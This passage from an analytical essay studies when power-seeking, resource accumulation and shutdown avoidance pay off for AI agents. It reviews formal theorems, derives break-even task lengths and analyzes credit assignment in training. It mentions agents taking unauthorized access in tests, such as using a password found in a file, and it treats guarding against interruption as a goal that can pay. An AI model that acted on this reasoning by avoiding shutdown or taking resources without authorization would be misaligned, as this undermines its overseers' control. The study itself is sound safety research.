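Finally, a longer task can add new options. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a game in which an agent is offered a different prize each day and must take it or wait, and taking a prize ends the game. With N prizes and randomly drawn preferences, the first prize is the best one only 1 time in N. Waiting on the first day is therefore right 50% of the time with two prizes, 90% with ten and 97% with thirty, so the ceiling rises with the length of the task. For the billing project, it matters whether the extra weeks bring decisions that an early choice could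 close off, such as how to handle a change in the client's requirements, or just more of the same work.

### The shortest and longest horizons

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, analyzes both extremes of the discount factor γ. If γ = 0, each action has only one possible outcome, and rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, then the most POWER-seeking action leads to the state with the most immediate successors.

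A short-sighted agent won't necessarily take that action. At γ = 0, an optimal agent moves to the neighboring state with the highest reward, whatever lies beyond it. In the hub example with T = 1, H has a POWER of 0.75 and L has 0.5, but the reward functions split evenly between them. Turner also gives a stronger example, with γ = 0.12 and rewards that tend to be high, in which the move to the state with less POWER has a 91% chance of being the best one.

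At γ = 1, an agent can't expect any action to increase its POWER, and staying put, where possible, seeks at least as much POWER as any other action. This is because delay doesn't reduce a reward's value at γ = 1, so a state's POWER already accounts for everything reachable from it. In the hub example, the starting state can reach four repeating states and has a POWER of 0.8. Moving to the hub lowers this to 0.75, and moving to L lowers it to 0.5. An agent with an endless horizon can at best avoid losing options, which fits option preservation much better than resource accumulation.

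Turner also proves that in any finite MDP, the ranking of states by POWER stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, so extending the horizon further doesn't change which states are most powerful. The hub example levels off in a similar way.

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and collaborators studied the horizons in between using gridworlds, which are MDPs laid out as mazes. They drew many random reward functions, computed the optimal policy for each and averaged the results to get the POWER of every cell. For a short-sighted agent, all junctions had about the same POWER, corridors had less and dead ends had the least. For a far-sighted agent, two junctions with the same number of exits could differ a lot. In one such pair, the farthest cell was at least 10 steps from one junction but no more than 7 from the other. As the discount factor rose from 0.01 to 0.99, POWER became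 concentrated in a few cells near the center of the maze. The same happened in an irregular maze of 220 cells.

With a longer horizon, an agent benefits less from having many possible next moves and more from being close to everything. In the billing project, that is roughly the difference between having a good set of commands and having access rights that cover the whole system. The comparison is loose, because the mazes contain nothing to collect and Harris computed the optimal policies directly rather than by training an agent.

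Harris also says that absolute POWER always increases with the planning horizon. This is true in the mazes, where the agent can stay in any cell, but not in general. The neighbor that sends the agent straight back is a counterexample.

An agent eventually gives up the POWER it gains. Turner compares the agent to a consumer who earns money in order to spend it, and Harris expects an agent's POWER to rise while it moves to a central position and fall as it approaches its objective. So if a task has a fixed end, options should be most valuable at some point before the end and worth nothing at the last step.

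### A model with resources in it

POWER is a property of states, and it reflects resources only if the states include them. A 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares includes resources explicitly. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes that model in detail.

In this model the world consists of regions. At each step the agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each of them, and this may yield new resources. It wants to maximize total utility, added up over regions and over a fixed number of steps without discounting. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that always returns the resources the agent puts in and sometimes yields more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three things about an agent that has a feasible cheap lunch in some region:

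- If the agent doesn't care what happens in the region, it loses nothing by adding the cheap lunch to an optimal strategy.
- If the extra resources also let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy draws resources from the region.
- If the agent does care about the region, but by no more than an amount c, the same conclusion holds when the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

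Their illustration is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 1 in any region to get a unit of energy, and can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. At every step, the agent earns points for each 1, equal to the weight of the region it is in. Suppose one region has weight 1 and another has weight 3. Burning a 1 in the first region to create a 1 in the second gains 2 points at every remaining step, or 20 points with ten steps left and 2,000 with a thousand. The agent makes the same trade in both cases, as long as there is time to spend the energy.

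Length has so little influence on this decision because, by definition, acquiring resources leaves the agent with no net loss. A quota request that takes two of the ten minutes available for fixing a bug is not a cheap lunch, since the agent never gets the two minutes back. The model does show that useful resources are worth taking when the agent loses nothing by taking them. Thorstad regards this as plausible but not especially new.

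### Objections from philosophers

Thorstad disputes the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue goals such as power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. This is a much stronger claim than the one at issue here. Thorstad raises five challenges to theorems that people cite in support of the stronger claim, and some of these challenges matter more than others to someone judging a training run.

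The premise-shifting objection is that the theorems prove something other than that claim, for instance that agents keep options open or avoid shutdown. This is correct, but keeping options open and avoiding shutdown are two of the five goals considered here, so the narrower conclusion is still relevant.

Designer neutrality is a more serious problem. The count weights every shuffle of the rewards equally, but developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues accept that some shuffles are likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They reply that a reward without bad incentives may still be hard to find. That may be so, but even a little knowledge about the reward can reverse the result. If the developer in the hub example has set R(L) to 0.9 and the other rewards are unknown, then in a very long task the hub is better only if A, B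 or C exceeds 0.9. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, down from 75%.

Thorstad makes a related point under the heading of amorality. Someone who meets an old lady can help her, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of swapping the true moral values of these acts among them would make one of the harmful acts the best choice, but this gives us no reason to expect a moderately decent person to harm her.

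The threat durability challenge is that a simple change might remove the danger. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it. In the hub example, replacing L with 27 such states would cut the share of reward functions that favor A, B or C in the long run from 75% to 10% (3 in 30). One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but points out that it gives up counting states, which the conclusion about shutdown also relied on.

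This objection seems right, and it suggests that we should instead count the outcomes that a training run's scoring can distinguish. A test suite that returns only "pass" or "fail" distinguishes two, however many states the software can be in.

The remaining challenge concerns the step from optimal policies to trained agents. The theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity yet simple enough for a basic reinforcement learning model to describe, which Thorstad calls the wise fool problem.

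Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a superintelligent agent called Sia would rationally choose if her desires were drawn at random. In a one-off decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. But she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to make choices that allow more choices later, and, in many decisions, to keep her present desires. In Gallow's simplest example of the last tendency, keeping her desires lets Sia choose between two outcomes, while changing them commits her to a third. If she values the three outcomes independently, keeping her desires is best two times in three.

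Gallow finds no general bias toward resources, technology, cognitive enhancement or survival. Sia, Gallow's example of an agent with random desires, may even risk her life for more choices. In one case, she can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Most of her possible plans involve playing at least once, so random desires will usually favor playing. This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown, which compares certain shutdown with every other outcome, whereas the roulette player accepts a risk of death in return for further choices. Keeping options open and staying in operation are therefore separate goals, so evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

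Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies that the case for continuity doesn't need random desires. An agent with any goal that takes time, like Omohundro's chess robot, achieves less of it if someone shuts the agent down early. The argument applies only to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no value in being corrected. Clark also concedes that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what an agent will do. Comparing short tasks with long ones requires knowing that size.

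Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute the other half of continuity, the idea that a rational agent will keep its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to take the necessary means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that goal, so it doesn't act irrationally by its own standards at any moment. A reader replying to Southan's LessWrong post of the same title finds it plausible that AI systems will judge future states by their present values, which would give them a reason to protect those values.

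Both sides argue about agents that reason about their own goals, but training reinforces behavior based on its results. An agent that stops working on the billing migration in the second week and starts tidying up the code will probably score worse, and training will then weaken whatever led to the lapse, whether or not the lapse was irrational. So the timing problem matters little for whether training strengthens keeping to an objective within one episode. It matters more for the claim that a trained agent would resist later changes to its goals.

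### From optimal policies to trained agents

Turner and colleagues prove their results only for optimal policies in finite MDPs. In most real tasks the agent can't see the full state, and even learned policies that outperform humans are rarely optimal. Irregular randomness in the environment can also break the symmetries that the theorems require. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over, but they leave it to later work to show this. Harris adds that, in general, trained agents don't actually optimize for reward. The agents in the gridworlds do so only because Harris computed the optimal policy for each reward function.

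Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of optimality in 2022. Their theorem covers decision-makers that are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing the parameters redirects the agent to a different outcome. Turner says that a greater proportion of parameter settings leads to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. Clark stresses that "tends to" still describes a family of objectives, not any particular agent.

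The hub example shows how weak the requirement is. It covers any rule for choosing among L, A, B and C that treats the four labels alike, so that swapping the rewards of two states swaps how often the rule picks them. Averaged over all shuffles of the rewards, such a rule ends up at L a quarter of the time and beyond the hub three quarters of the time. This holds for both a perfect optimizer and a rule that ignores the rewards and picks one of the four states at random. The 75% comes from three of the four states being beyond the hub, so the agent needs no interest in power.

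Whether training is retargetable in this sense is an empirical question. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different reward settings would give an agent different internal goals, in which case their theorem would apply to advanced reinforcement learning, but they call this speculation. One reason to doubt that language model training is retargetable is that a model that has learned from human text starts out with strong tendencies, so some outcomes will be much easier to train into it than others. If an agent never tries a route during training, a reward at the end of it has no effect.

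In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered all the goals that would fit the rewards an agent received in training. They argue that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown when it meets a new situation. As Clark points out, this is an analysis, not an experiment, and it assumes that the agent has acquired such a goal. Unlike the original theorems, it accounts for what training has already settled. But its conclusion is about what an agent does in new situations after training. It doesn't establish that training rewarded avoiding shutdown, or that longer tasks would reward it more.

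The count is more directly useful for judging a training run if we treat the reward functions as the developer's own mixture of tasks. Suppose a developer trains an agent on many different assignments in the same software environment. The 75% then means that going to the hub is the right first move in three quarters of the assignments, so a habit of going there would be worth strengthening. On a single assignment with a known reward and no surprises, the agent needs only the best route, and the other options at the hub are useless. The reader can therefore check how varied the tasks are and how often something unexpected happens during them. A real mixture won't be uniform, so the exact figure of 75% won't apply.

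### Where the five goals appear

The theorems support option preservation most directly, and Gallow reaches a similar result by a different method. They also support continuity when shutdown closes off all other options, which is how Turner and colleagues represent it. Turner and colleagues prove nothing directly about resource accumulation. They conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources when γ is close to 1, but Thorstad objects that they give hardly any argument for this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a result about resources, but it applies only to resources that are free.

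The theorems can't represent information and tool competence as goals to pursue. The agent can always see which state it is in, and an optimal policy already takes full account of how every action turns out, so the agent has nothing to find out. It also makes the best possible use of every action, so it has no skill to improve. The theorems therefore can't be used to compare these two goals, which short tasks supposedly reward most, with the other three at any task length.

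The theorems also leave out most of the downsides of pursuing an instrumental goal. In the hub example, the only downside of getting the three options is spending one step at H, where the average reward is 0.5. Someone who requests a computing quota spends working time on the request, may have to pay for capacity that goes unused, and may be refused. A count of reward functions includes none of these factors, so it can't be used to rank the five goals for a ten-minute bug fix or a month-long project.

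## Calculating the task length at which each goal starts to pay

The theorems leave out the effort that pursuing a goal takes. When that effort is included, each goal has a break-even length, the task length above which the goal's benefits outweigh the effort. There seem to be no published break-even lengths for AI agents, but two short formulas cover most of what a coding agent does. One is for investments, which speed up later work, and the other is for safeguards, which protect work against loss.

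### Two formulas

Suppose a task gives the agent T hours, and the reward grows with the amount of work it does. Without any preparation, it does T hours' worth of work. It could instead spend the first c hours on something that raises its later speed by a fraction g, so that g = 0.5 means 50% more work per hour. It then does (T − c)(1 + g) hours' worth, which is more than T when

T > c(1 + g)/g.

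The same condition holds if the amount of work is fixed and the reward depends on finishing early. With preparation, a job of T hours takes c + T/(1 + g) hours, which is less than T when T exceeds the same threshold. The task has to be more than twice as long as the preparation if preparing doubles the agent's speed, and more than 11 times as long if it adds only 10%.

For a safeguard, suppose that something can destroy all the agent's work, such as a failed database migration with no way back, and that it strikes at a constant rate of h per hour. The chance of getting through T hours is exp(−hT), so an unprotected agent ends up with T × exp(−hT) hours' worth of work on average. An agent that spends c hours on a perfect safeguard always ends up with T − c. Dividing both by T shows that the safeguard pays when

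1 − c/T > exp(−hT).

When hT is small, exp(−hT) is close to 1 − hT, and the condition becomes roughly T > √(c/h). The square root appears because a longer task increases both the chance of a loss and the amount of work that would be lost.

Engineers who run large computers use a very similar formula to decide how often to save a program's state. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues rederive this rule from 1974 in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). The least time is lost when the interval between saves is √(2 × time per save × average time between failures). If a save takes three minutes and failures come every 500 hours on average, the program should save about every seven hours. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains that the rule balances the time spent saving against the work lost in each failure, which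 averages half an interval.

The extra factor of 2 comes from that half. A program that fails can redo the lost work, whereas the safeguard formula is for losses that are final. The safeguard threshold is therefore about 40% longer for an agent that can start again.

### Five thresholds

The next table applies the formulas to one example of each goal. All the costs, speedups and risks are invented for illustration.

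| Goal | Example | Cost | Benefit | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Reading the documentation | 2 minutes | 50% faster | 6 minutes |
| Tool competence | Writing a script that reproduces a bug | 10 minutes | 50% faster | 30 minutes |
| Option preservation | Keeping the old database as a fallback | 15 minutes | Removes a 1% risk per hour of losing everything | About 5 hours |
| Resource accumulation | Obtaining more computing power | 4 hours | 25% faster | 20 hours |
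| Continuity | Guarding against interruption | 1 hour | Removes a 0.2% risk per hour of losing everything | About 23 hours |

With these inputs, the hypothesis about short and long tasks holds. In a ten-minute task, an agent that reads the documentation does 12 minutes' worth of work, while one that writes the script has no time left to use it. Acquiring computing power or protection against interruption increases the amount of work done only in tasks that last most of a day or longer.

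T is the agent's own working time within a single episode. If the whole billing project is one episode of 32 hours, all five examples are worthwhile. If the developer scores it in 20 separate pieces of 1.6 hours each, only the documentation and the script are worthwhile.

Tool competence also includes skills the agent already has when a task begins. Once training has taught a model to use a debugger well, the model spends almost no time learning that skill in later episodes, so the skill helps on tasks of almost any length.

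### Why cost decides the order

The order in the table depends on the invented figures for how long each goal takes. An agent might get more computing power in one minute by running a command that raises its quota or by finding a working password in a file. The threshold for accumulating resources would then drop from 20 hours to 5 minutes, which is below the threshold for reading the documentation. Doing so would be worthwhile even in a ten-minute bug fix. This case is realistic, since agents have taken unauthorized access in tests.

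The relevant quantity is the working time the agent loses. A request that takes four hours to approve takes up only a few minutes of working time if the agent can keep working in the meantime.

Bostrom applies the same reasoning on a much larger scale. A superintelligent agent could collect resources across much of the universe for the one-time effort of building a self-copying space probe, so expanding could be worthwhile even if the agent had little use for the extra resources.

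The time a safeguard takes has a weaker effect on the threshold, which grows only with the square root of that time. If guarding against interruption takes a minute instead of an hour, the threshold falls from about 23 hours to just under three. The risk of shutdown also matters. In a ten-minute task with a 50% chance of shutdown, a one-minute safeguard lets the agent keep 90% of its potential work instead of an average of half. Developers who include many shutdowns in short training tasks therefore make continuity worth protecting in those tasks too.

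So the hypothesis is largely that getting information tends to take little effort, while getting resources and protection tends to take a lot. That is plausible in a company where people have to approve each request, but much less plausible in a training environment where one command is enough to get either.

The thresholds also don't show how much a goal helps on longer tasks. In a 40-hour task, spending four hours to get more computing power increases the work done by 12.5%, and guarding against interruption increases it by about 6%. In a 160-hour task, the gains are 22% and 37%. The gain from computing power can't exceed the 25% speedup it provides, but the gain from guarding against interruption keeps growing with task length because an unprotected agent becomes more likely to lose everything.

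### How information gains value with length

Reading the documentation speeds up work the agent would have done anyway. Information can also change what the agent chooses to do, and this kind is more valuable when the agent has more choices left to make.

Suppose an agent has to make the same choice T times, such as whether to use a software library it knows or a new one for each of a series of similar jobs. The familiar option always gives a reward of 0.5. The untried option also gives a fixed reward, but the agent doesn't know how large it is, and any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

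If the agent tries the new option once, it expects 0.5, so the trial costs nothing on average. After that, it can use whichever option is better. Half the time the new option turns out worse, and the agent goes back to 0.5. The other half of the time it turns out better, and pays 0.75 on average. The average over both cases is 0.625, which is 0.125 more than the familiar option pays. The trial is therefore worth

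0.125(T − 1).

The average total gain from trying the new option is zero for a single choice, about 1.1 for ten choices and 12.4 for a hundred. If the familiar option is better, with a reward of 0.8, trying the new one loses an average of 0.3 on the first choice and gains an average of only 0.02 on each later one, so it raises the average total reward only when there are more than 16 choices.

People behave roughly as this predicts. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* reports on a game in which participants chose repeatedly among several options. When more choices remained, they picked the high-value option less often and the unfamiliar one more often.

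There is similar evidence from training language models. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on games and simulated shopping in two ways. One rewarded each attempt at a problem separately. The other linked up to three attempts at the same problem, so that actions in the first attempt also earned credit for the results of the second, weighted by 0.6, and the third, weighted by 0.36.

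The difference was clearest in Minesweeper, a puzzle in which each click reveals something about where the mines are. The model trained on linked attempts solved 44.1% of the puzzles on its first attempt, compared with 52.0% for the best model trained on separate attempts, but within three attempts it solved 74.4%, compared with 55.1%. This is what we would expect if the model had learned to give up some immediate success for information.

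The longer reward horizon may not account for the whole difference, because the linked training also taught the model to write notes after each failure and use them in the next attempt. But Jiang and colleagues also varied the weight on later attempts while keeping the rest of the method the same. Giving weight to later attempts helped, and the best weight was about 0.9 for Minesweeper and about 0.6 for the shopping task.

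### Option value in economics

Economists have worked out what extra options, like those in the hub example, are worth when a decision can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher studied choices about the natural environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Fisher set out the basic model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). In the model, someone can develop a piece of land now or wait until a second period to decide. Development is permanent, and the second-period benefits of developing or preserving the land become known only when that period starts.

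Let A and B be the uncertain second-period benefits of preservation and development. A person who waits can choose the better one after learning both, which is worth E[max(A, B)] on average. A person who has to choose now, using only the averages, gets max(E[A], E[B]). The option value is the difference:

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]).

This option value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. Fisher stresses that keeping the option and learning more are valuable only together, because the person needs both new information and the ability to act on it. For example, a fallback database is useful only if the agent finds out in time whether the new one works.

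*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the flexibility is worth $86.

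The $86 is a net figure. Committing now to build next year, whatever happens to the price, would be worth about $273. Learning the price before deciding adds about $114 to that, while the delay costs about $27. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning if one waits, here $114, while the measure used for investments is the net value of waiting, here $86. Fisher had treated the two as equivalent. The net value is the relevant one for training, because the time an agent spends keeping an option open can also lower its score.

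The net value of waiting can be large. According to *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), it may be best to put off an irreversible project until its benefits are twice its costs.

Pindyck notes that irreversibility matters less when there is less time to delay. This suggests that very short tasks give little reason to preserve options, but option value doesn't always grow with length. Suppose the widget market lasts only a fixed number of years and everything else in the example stays the same. With seven years or fewer, the option to wait is worth nothing, because the factory would lose money even at the higher price. The option is worth most with 14 years, at about $159, and then gradually falls toward $86 as the market lasts longer. From 14 years on, building at once is profitable too, and each further year adds more to its value than to the value of waiting, because waiting leads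 to a factory only half the time.

For an agent, too, option value may fall if the extra weeks of a longer task mainly increase the cost of delay.

### Resources that produce more resources

A single increase in computing power makes an agent faster by a fixed percentage. Some resources can help more, because the agent can use them to get further resources. For example, an agent that runs a business can use the profits to expand it.

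Suppose an agent's capacity grows by 10% an hour, compounded continuously, while it reinvests everything and does no rewarded work. If it reinvests for the first s hours of a T-hour task and works for the rest, it produces e^(0.1s) × (T − s). Output is highest when s = T − 10, so the agent should reinvest until the last ten hours. In a task of ten hours or less, it shouldn't reinvest at all.

| Task length | Gain from one trial of a new option | Gain from reinvesting |
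|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 7 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 161 |
| 100 | 12.4 | About 81,000 |

Task length is measured in choices for the trial and in hours for reinvesting, and the rewards are also in different units, so only the growth down each column can be compared. The gain from the trial grows linearly with task length, while the gain from reinvesting grows exponentially.

The turnpike theorem in growth economics is a general result of this kind. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, trace the name to a 1958 passage on economic planning, in which Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow compare the fastest growth path to a highway beside a network of small roads. On a short trip, the best route may never touch the highway. On a long one, "it will always pay to get on to the turnpike", even if this adds some distance at both ends.

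Trélat and Zuazua prove a version for a standard class of control problems, in which the turnpike is a steady state. At time t, the distance between the best path and the turnpike is at most a constant multiple of

e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)),

where ν is a positive number that doesn't depend on T. The multiple depends on where the path starts and ends, but not on T either. The first term matters only near the start and the second only near the end. When the task gets longer, nearly all the additional time goes into the middle, which the best path spends close to the turnpike.

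This is instrumental convergence caused by task length. Agents with different final goals would spend the middle of a long task in much the same way and differ mainly near the end. In the growth version, they would all spend the middle accumulating resources as fast as possible.

The result depends on assumptions that real tasks may not meet. A coding agent usually can't use its computing quota to get a bigger one, and a business eventually runs out of customers or meets other limits. The theorem also describes the best path, which a trained agent may never find. Still, it implies that the hypothesis about resources should hold most strongly in long tasks where resources can produce more resources and larger results keep earning more reward.

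### Long tasks and open-ended tasks

The formulas so far assume that more work, or faster work, always earns more reward, but this isn't true of many tasks. For example, a developer may give the agent a fixed test, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Once the agent has passed, more resources don't increase its reward.

Suppose a coding job needs 40 hours of work and has a deadline of 60 hours. With the extra computing power, the agent finishes in 4 + 40/1.25 = 36 hours instead of 40. It passes either way, so finishing four hours earlier doesn't change its reward. If the deadline were 38 hours, the agent would pass only with the extra computing power. On a fixed test, then, more speed increases the reward only when the agent needs it to meet the deadline and can meet the deadline with it. With a deadline of 38 hours, this is true of jobs that need between 38 and 42.5 hours of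 work.

Safeguards, by contrast, do increase the expected reward under the 60-hour deadline. An unprotected agent has about a 92% chance of completing the 40 hours without an interruption that destroys its work. Spending an hour on protection raises this to 100%, and because the agent has time to spare, the extra hour doesn't reduce the reward. A fixed test with a generous deadline can therefore reward continuity and having a fallback without rewarding resource accumulation. Once the agent has passed the test, continuity no longer increases the reward either.

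An open-ended version of the job might reward the agent for every further reduction in the billing system's running costs. With extra computing power, the agent can then do 195 hours' worth of work in 160 hours, and all of it can earn reward.

A short task can also be open-ended, such as making a program run as fast as possible in ten minutes. The agent has no time for a four-hour request for more computing power, but if it can get the same power in one minute, it can do 11.25 minutes' worth of work. The task's length determines whether the agent can make up the time it spends getting the power, and open-endedness determines whether the additional work increases the reward. The hypothesis treats long tasks and open-ended tasks together, but resource accumulation depends much more on open-endedness than continuity does.

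### How the training environment changes the thresholds

An agent has little reason to gather more resources when its environment already supplies plenty. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* gives some idea of how much extra resources help on current tasks. Anthropic's engineers ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, under six limits on computing resources. Tripling the limit from the recommended amount did not clearly change the success rate. Most of the tasks that crashed under the tighter limit would have failed anyway.

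Removing the limit raised the success rate by almost another 4 percentage points, because the agent could then do things like install large packages and run memory-intensive test suites. On SWE-bench, another set of coding tasks, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. In both cases, the engineers supplied the resources, so the agent spent no time acquiring them. If it had to, the net benefit would be smaller.

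The Terminal-Bench developers used the same method for version 4.0, released in 2026. They ran the tasks with ample resources, then set limits that didn't affect the scores. If a training environment does the same, g for further resources is close to zero. The four-hour request for computing power, which was worthwhile for tasks longer than 20 hours at g = 0.25, is worthwhile only for tasks longer than 404 hours at g = 0.01, and never at g = 0. In a very restrictive environment, where the same request would double the agent's speed, it is worthwhile for tasks longer than 8 hours.

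Resets shorten the time an agent has to benefit from what it builds or acquires. If the environment returns to its starting state after each attempt, the agent loses its scripts and extra quota, so they have to be worth the effort within that attempt. Information can survive a reset if the agent keeps its memory. In Jiang and colleagues' linked attempts, each attempt began from the same state, but the model could use what it had recorded about the earlier ones.

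With the invented numbers, reading the documentation for two minutes isn't worthwhile in a single five-minute attempt, but it is over three linked five-minute attempts if the agent keeps notes and the reward depends on the total work. Linking attempts doesn't make it more worthwhile to acquire a quota that disappears at every reset. Frequent resets therefore favor information over resources, even when the reward horizon spans several attempts.

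Deadlines limit T directly. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours for every task, and the best models rarely or never run out of time. In an environment with that limit, the table's examples of computing power and protection against interruption could never be worthwhile, even if the work were open-ended, because their thresholds are 20 hours and about 23 hours.

Whether an instrumental goal is worthwhile also depends on how much time is left in the task. In a 40-hour open-ended task, requesting computing power is worthwhile only in the first 20 hours, because the agent needs the remaining time to recover the four hours the request takes. Protecting against interruption is worthwhile until about 27 hours in, even though it requires a longer task than requesting computing power does when the agent acts at the start. It stays worthwhile for longer because the agent has accumulated a lot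 of work by then, and a single interruption could destroy it all.

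## Judging whether training can register a delayed payoff

Training can fail to strengthen an instrumental goal even when the goal is worth pursuing on a task. For example, the agent learns to request more computing quota on the first day of the billing project only if training connects the request to the time it saves in the final week. Working out which earlier actions to strengthen for a later reward is called credit assignment.

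### Predicting text and acting

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it predicts the next token of existing text. At each position its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss.

In pretraining, the text doesn't depend on the model's predictions. Whatever the model predicts at position 50, the same token follows at position 51. The network can compute something at one position and reuse it at a later one, but it can't make the later text easier to predict by changing it. So pretraining gives no credit for effects on later text.

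Suppose the pretraining text includes an engineer's work log with a request for more quota. Predicting that request lowers the model's loss, whether or not the quota turned out to be useful. A pretrained model may therefore request quota, make backups and save notes because people in its training text do, but pretraining doesn't reinforce these habits based on whether they help the model's own later work. The same is true of training a model to predict example transcripts of good work.

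In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions lead to the situations it faces later, and its reward depends on how those situations turn out. An action that improves the agent's later position raises its average reward, so training can reinforce that action.

### How a final reward reaches an early action

*Agentic ESOpt* (2026), which proposes a different training method for long tasks, gives the standard formula for an episode of N actions with a single reward at the end:

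g = (R − b) × [∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇ log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + ∇ log π(a_N | s_N)]

Here g is the adjustment to the network's weights, before the developer scales it. R is the final reward, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward over several attempts at the same task. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. As in the example with eight attempts, every action becomes more likely if R is above b and less likely if R is below it.

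All N actions get the same factor, R − b. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out that choosing the right interface to another program therefore gets the same credit as formatting the output, although the choice may decide the outcome and the formatting hardly matters. The difference between them shows up only in the average over many episodes.

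Without discounting, the delay itself plays no part in the formula. Long episodes are difficult because so many other actions share the same reward.

### A signal-to-noise model

To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose a developer can train on B actions in total, divided into B/N episodes of N actions each. An episode's final reward is the sum of its actions' contributions, and each contribution includes independent noise with standard deviation σ. The episode's reward then has a standard deviation of σ√N.

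To find the effect of one action, training in effect compares episodes that include it with episodes that don't. The standard error of an average over B/N episodes is

σ√N / √(B/N) = Nσ/√B.

Comparing two halves of the episodes doubles this, but the factor of 2 can be left out because it is the same at every length. Length matters in two ways, because a longer episode contains more noise and the developer can run fewer of them.

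The next table shows the size of an effect divided by its standard error, for a million actions and σ = 1 point. The three task lengths correspond to the ten-minute bug, one of the 20 pieces of the billing project, and the whole project. A ratio well above 1 means the effect can be distinguished from the noise.

| Behavior | 20 actions | 192 actions | 3,840 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off action that adds 1 point | 50 | 5.2 | 0.26 |
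| An early action that adds 0.01 points to every later action | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A skill that adds 0.01 points per use, where the agent decides at each action whether to use it | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.16 |

The one-off action always adds 1 point, while the standard error grows in proportion to the episode length N, so the ratio of the action's payoff to the standard error falls as 1/N. To keep that ratio constant, the developer would have to increase the training budget in proportion to N².

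The benefit of the early action and the standard error grow at the same rate as episodes get longer, so their ratio stays the same. A skill also keeps its ratio of 10 if the agent uses it throughout some episodes and not at all in others. If the agent instead varies its use of the skill from one action to the next, training gets N observations of the skill per episode, but each observation still includes the noise in the whole episode's reward, so the ratio falls as 1/√N.

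For the five goals, this means long episodes favor actions with lasting effects over small local gains. Reading one log entry to fix one error is a local gain, while reading the documentation, writing a script or securing more computing power can speed up everything that follows. The calculation therefore supports the part of the hypothesis about resources, but it puts information at a disadvantage only when the agent uses that information just once.

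Rare disasters need a separate calculation, because guarding against an interruption that destroys all the work helps only in episodes where one happens. If such losses are the only source of noise and most episodes have none, the ratio is roughly the square root of the number of losses in unprotected episodes. At one action every 30 seconds, a million actions take about 8,300 hours. If half the episodes are unprotected and the risk is 0.2% an hour, those episodes include about eight losses, and the ratio is about 3. Dividing the same million actions into longer or shorter episodes barely changes this number. If the training environment never interrupts the agent, training can't strengthen the safeguard, however long the episodes are, and will slightly discourage spending time on it.

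### Where the model fails

The middle row depends on noise being independent from one action to the next. In a real project, a bad design decision on the first day can make everything afterwards worse. In the extreme case where all the noise in an episode points the same way, the standard error becomes N√N × σ/√B. By the earlier conversion, the quota request saves 576 actions. If each action is worth 1 point, the ratio for the whole project is 150 with independent noise but only 2.4 in the extreme case. A baseline taken from several attempts at the same task removes the noise caused by differences in task difficulty, but not the noise caused by the agent's own early choices.

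An experiment in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) supports the 1/√N in the last row. Agents had to recognize a new handwritten digit at every step. Their answers didn't affect which digit came next, so rewarding them for later results only added noise. The number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the reward horizon, apart from a fixed starting amount. A ratio of 1/√N implies this growth, since the ratio also increases with the square root of the amount of training.

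Delayed payoffs can also be much harder to register than the model implies. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), the same action can lead to very different final results, and this variance can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) distinguishes finding a good action from learning that it is good. An agent may find the action after a moderate number of attempts, but the number it needs to estimate the action's long-run benefit can grow exponentially with the remaining length of the episode.

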